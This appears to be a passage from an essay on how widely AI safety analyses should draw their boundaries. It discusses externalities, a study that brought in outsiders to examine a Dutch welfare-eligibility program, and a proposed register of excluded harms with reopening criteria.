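The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared AI safety with the US agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical harm but isn't expected to stop discrimination or help laid-off workers. On this view, if engineers are responsible for every value, they have no definite test that a product could fail. A vague standard also helps companies that want to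 present a more capable model as a safer one.

Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether the expansion is good overall. They warn that safety could become "operationally meaningless" if everything is a safety issue, but also that the traditional definition may miss real harms. One benefit they see in the confusion is that developers increasingly have to specify which harms a safety case covers and for whom.

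The critics have a good case about the word "safety", but it only partly supports a narrow boundary, because their complaint is about which kinds of harm count rather than how indirect or delayed the harm is. Seven of the eight harms in the ambulance table are deaths or physical injuries, which the traditional definition covers however many decisions or years separate them from their cause. Only the caller's terror raises the question of concept creep. The ambulance service could also study unfair treatment of the village without calling it a safety issue.

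### The case for a wide one

An organisation that chooses its own boundary has a reason to leave out costs that other people pay. Suppose the software lets the ambulance service close a station and save €200,000 a year, but the longer ambulance journeys cost injured cyclists and the hospitals that treat them €300,000 a year. The service's accounts show a gain, although the combined result is a loss of €100,000 a year. Economists call such costs externalities. Iden, Zwarg and Abdou, in *Risk Analysis Technique for the Evaluation of AI Technologies*, write that people have often overlooked them or deliberately obscured them.

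Their remedy is to trace effects outwards. They distinguish the main agent, those who take part on purpose, third parties the agent meets by chance, and people elsewhere whom the agent may not know exist. For each event, the analyst asks what else it affects through, for example, energy, data, transport or employment, then asks the same about every new event. "Transport" would lead from the dispatch software to the cyclist, and "employment" to the dispatcher who is losing skill. In their own examples, the chain leads from a data centre to the health of people who live near mines. They explain how to extend the chain but give no rule for ending it, so an analyst would still need one of the other rules.

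The other argument for a wide boundary is that analysts miss hazards when they fix the boundary in advance. For example, the trail software's analysts had to search beyond the usual boundary to find that it might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds a similar weakness in twelve frameworks, in which companies assess preset categories such as cyberattacks but don't set up ways to find risks outside them.

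### Asking people outside the system

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested what outsiders could add. They studied a Dutch city that uses a program called Avola to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The program applies rules written from the law, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The city describes it in a public register of algorithms.

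Eight people took part: four from the city's staff, two from the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of them joined mapping workshops. The researchers gave them a large printed map, based mainly on the register, of Avola and the bodies that oversee it, and asked them to mark what was missing. The researchers then used the six maps in an STPA.

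Each group added different things to the map. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve the program. People from the civil society organisations added ways to complain, such as through the data protection authority and the civil courts, and asked whether the city's risk assessments still applied to the current version. Ombudsman staff added the least. One of them said the meeting between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

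Through the analysis, the researchers found hazards that they say they couldn't have seen from the register alone. For example, the register stresses that a caseworker has the final say, but a civil society participant noted that it doesn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, or have to justify every disagreement with the program. An ombudsman participant said that personal data might be out of date. If the caseworker trusted the program and missed the error, a resident could wrongly lose benefits. The city might then handle each complaint separately and never notice a pattern.

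The researchers also read an internal impact assessment. Its response to a question about error rates was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Without a number, an excluded harm ends up being counted as zero.

The study shows that outsiders can add useful information, but it doesn't show how much harm this prevents. The hazards are possibilities, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. They also had internal documents, so some of their findings didn't depend on the participants. No welfare applicants took part. The researchers deliberately chose intermediaries who already act for residents, which is practical but leaves professionals to choose which harms to consider. Both ombudsman participants doubted that a system map could convey how a decision affects a person.

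### A register of excluded harms

Analysts can analyse a short list of harms in depth and keep a second list of the harms they left out, so that the analysis isn't endless and its omissions are visible.

They would start by stating the boundary in full. The software company might write: "We analyse harm to callers within thirty days of the call, including harm that passes through a dispatcher's decision." Anyone can then see that cyclists and later illness are missing. For each excluded harm, the company gives a reason, names who takes it over, tells them what they need to know, and says what evidence would reopen the question:

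| Excluded harm | Reason | Who takes it over | What they receive | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few crews | The company can't hire any | Ambulance service | Times and places where no crew was free | The software starts recommending how many crews to employ |
| Injured cyclists | About one every two years at present | City road safety team | Distance driven per call, by route | Distance per call rises by 10% |
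| Heart failure after thirty days | The company never sees the patients again | Hospital | Each patient's waiting time | Patients who waited longer fall ill more often |

Listing another party as responsible for a harm doesn't oblige it to act, so that party has to agree in writing. If the city refuses to take responsibility for harm to cyclists, the company should put that harm back into its own analysis until someone accepts it. When the company hands over a harm, it also has to share the relevant data. Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk register should also record the assumptions behind it, the methods used and every later change. The record of changes matters for software that may be quite different a year later.

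The evidence that reopens a question should arrive early. The service would know within weeks if its ambulances were driving further. Suppose the company instead waited for injuries, and reopened the question only after two cyclists were injured in one year. If injuries happen at random, at an average of one every two years, the company would have a 9% chance of a false alarm each year. If longer drives doubled that rate, it would have only a 26% chance of noticing within a year.

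Reviewing a register of 50 entries twice a year, at four hours per entry each time, would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's work. A small company could begin with its ten most serious exclusions. Linking waiting times to hospital records also raises privacy questions. De Troya and colleagues warn that documentation burdens public bodies that are already short of staff, and that merely stating that an assessment has been done can give the public a false sense of security.

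A register can't include harms that nobody has thought of, although inviting outsiders to contribute may leave fewer of them. It also can't ensure that the reasons given are honest, or determine how many injured cyclists are acceptable.

A single register also doesn't show how small additions by many developers add up. Ten companies could each exclude the same kind of attack because their own model adds only one a year. A regulator could add up the figures from all ten registers, but the sum would mean little unless the companies had used the same baseline. It would still be too low if each had used its rivals' models as the baseline, as the example of companies A and B shows.
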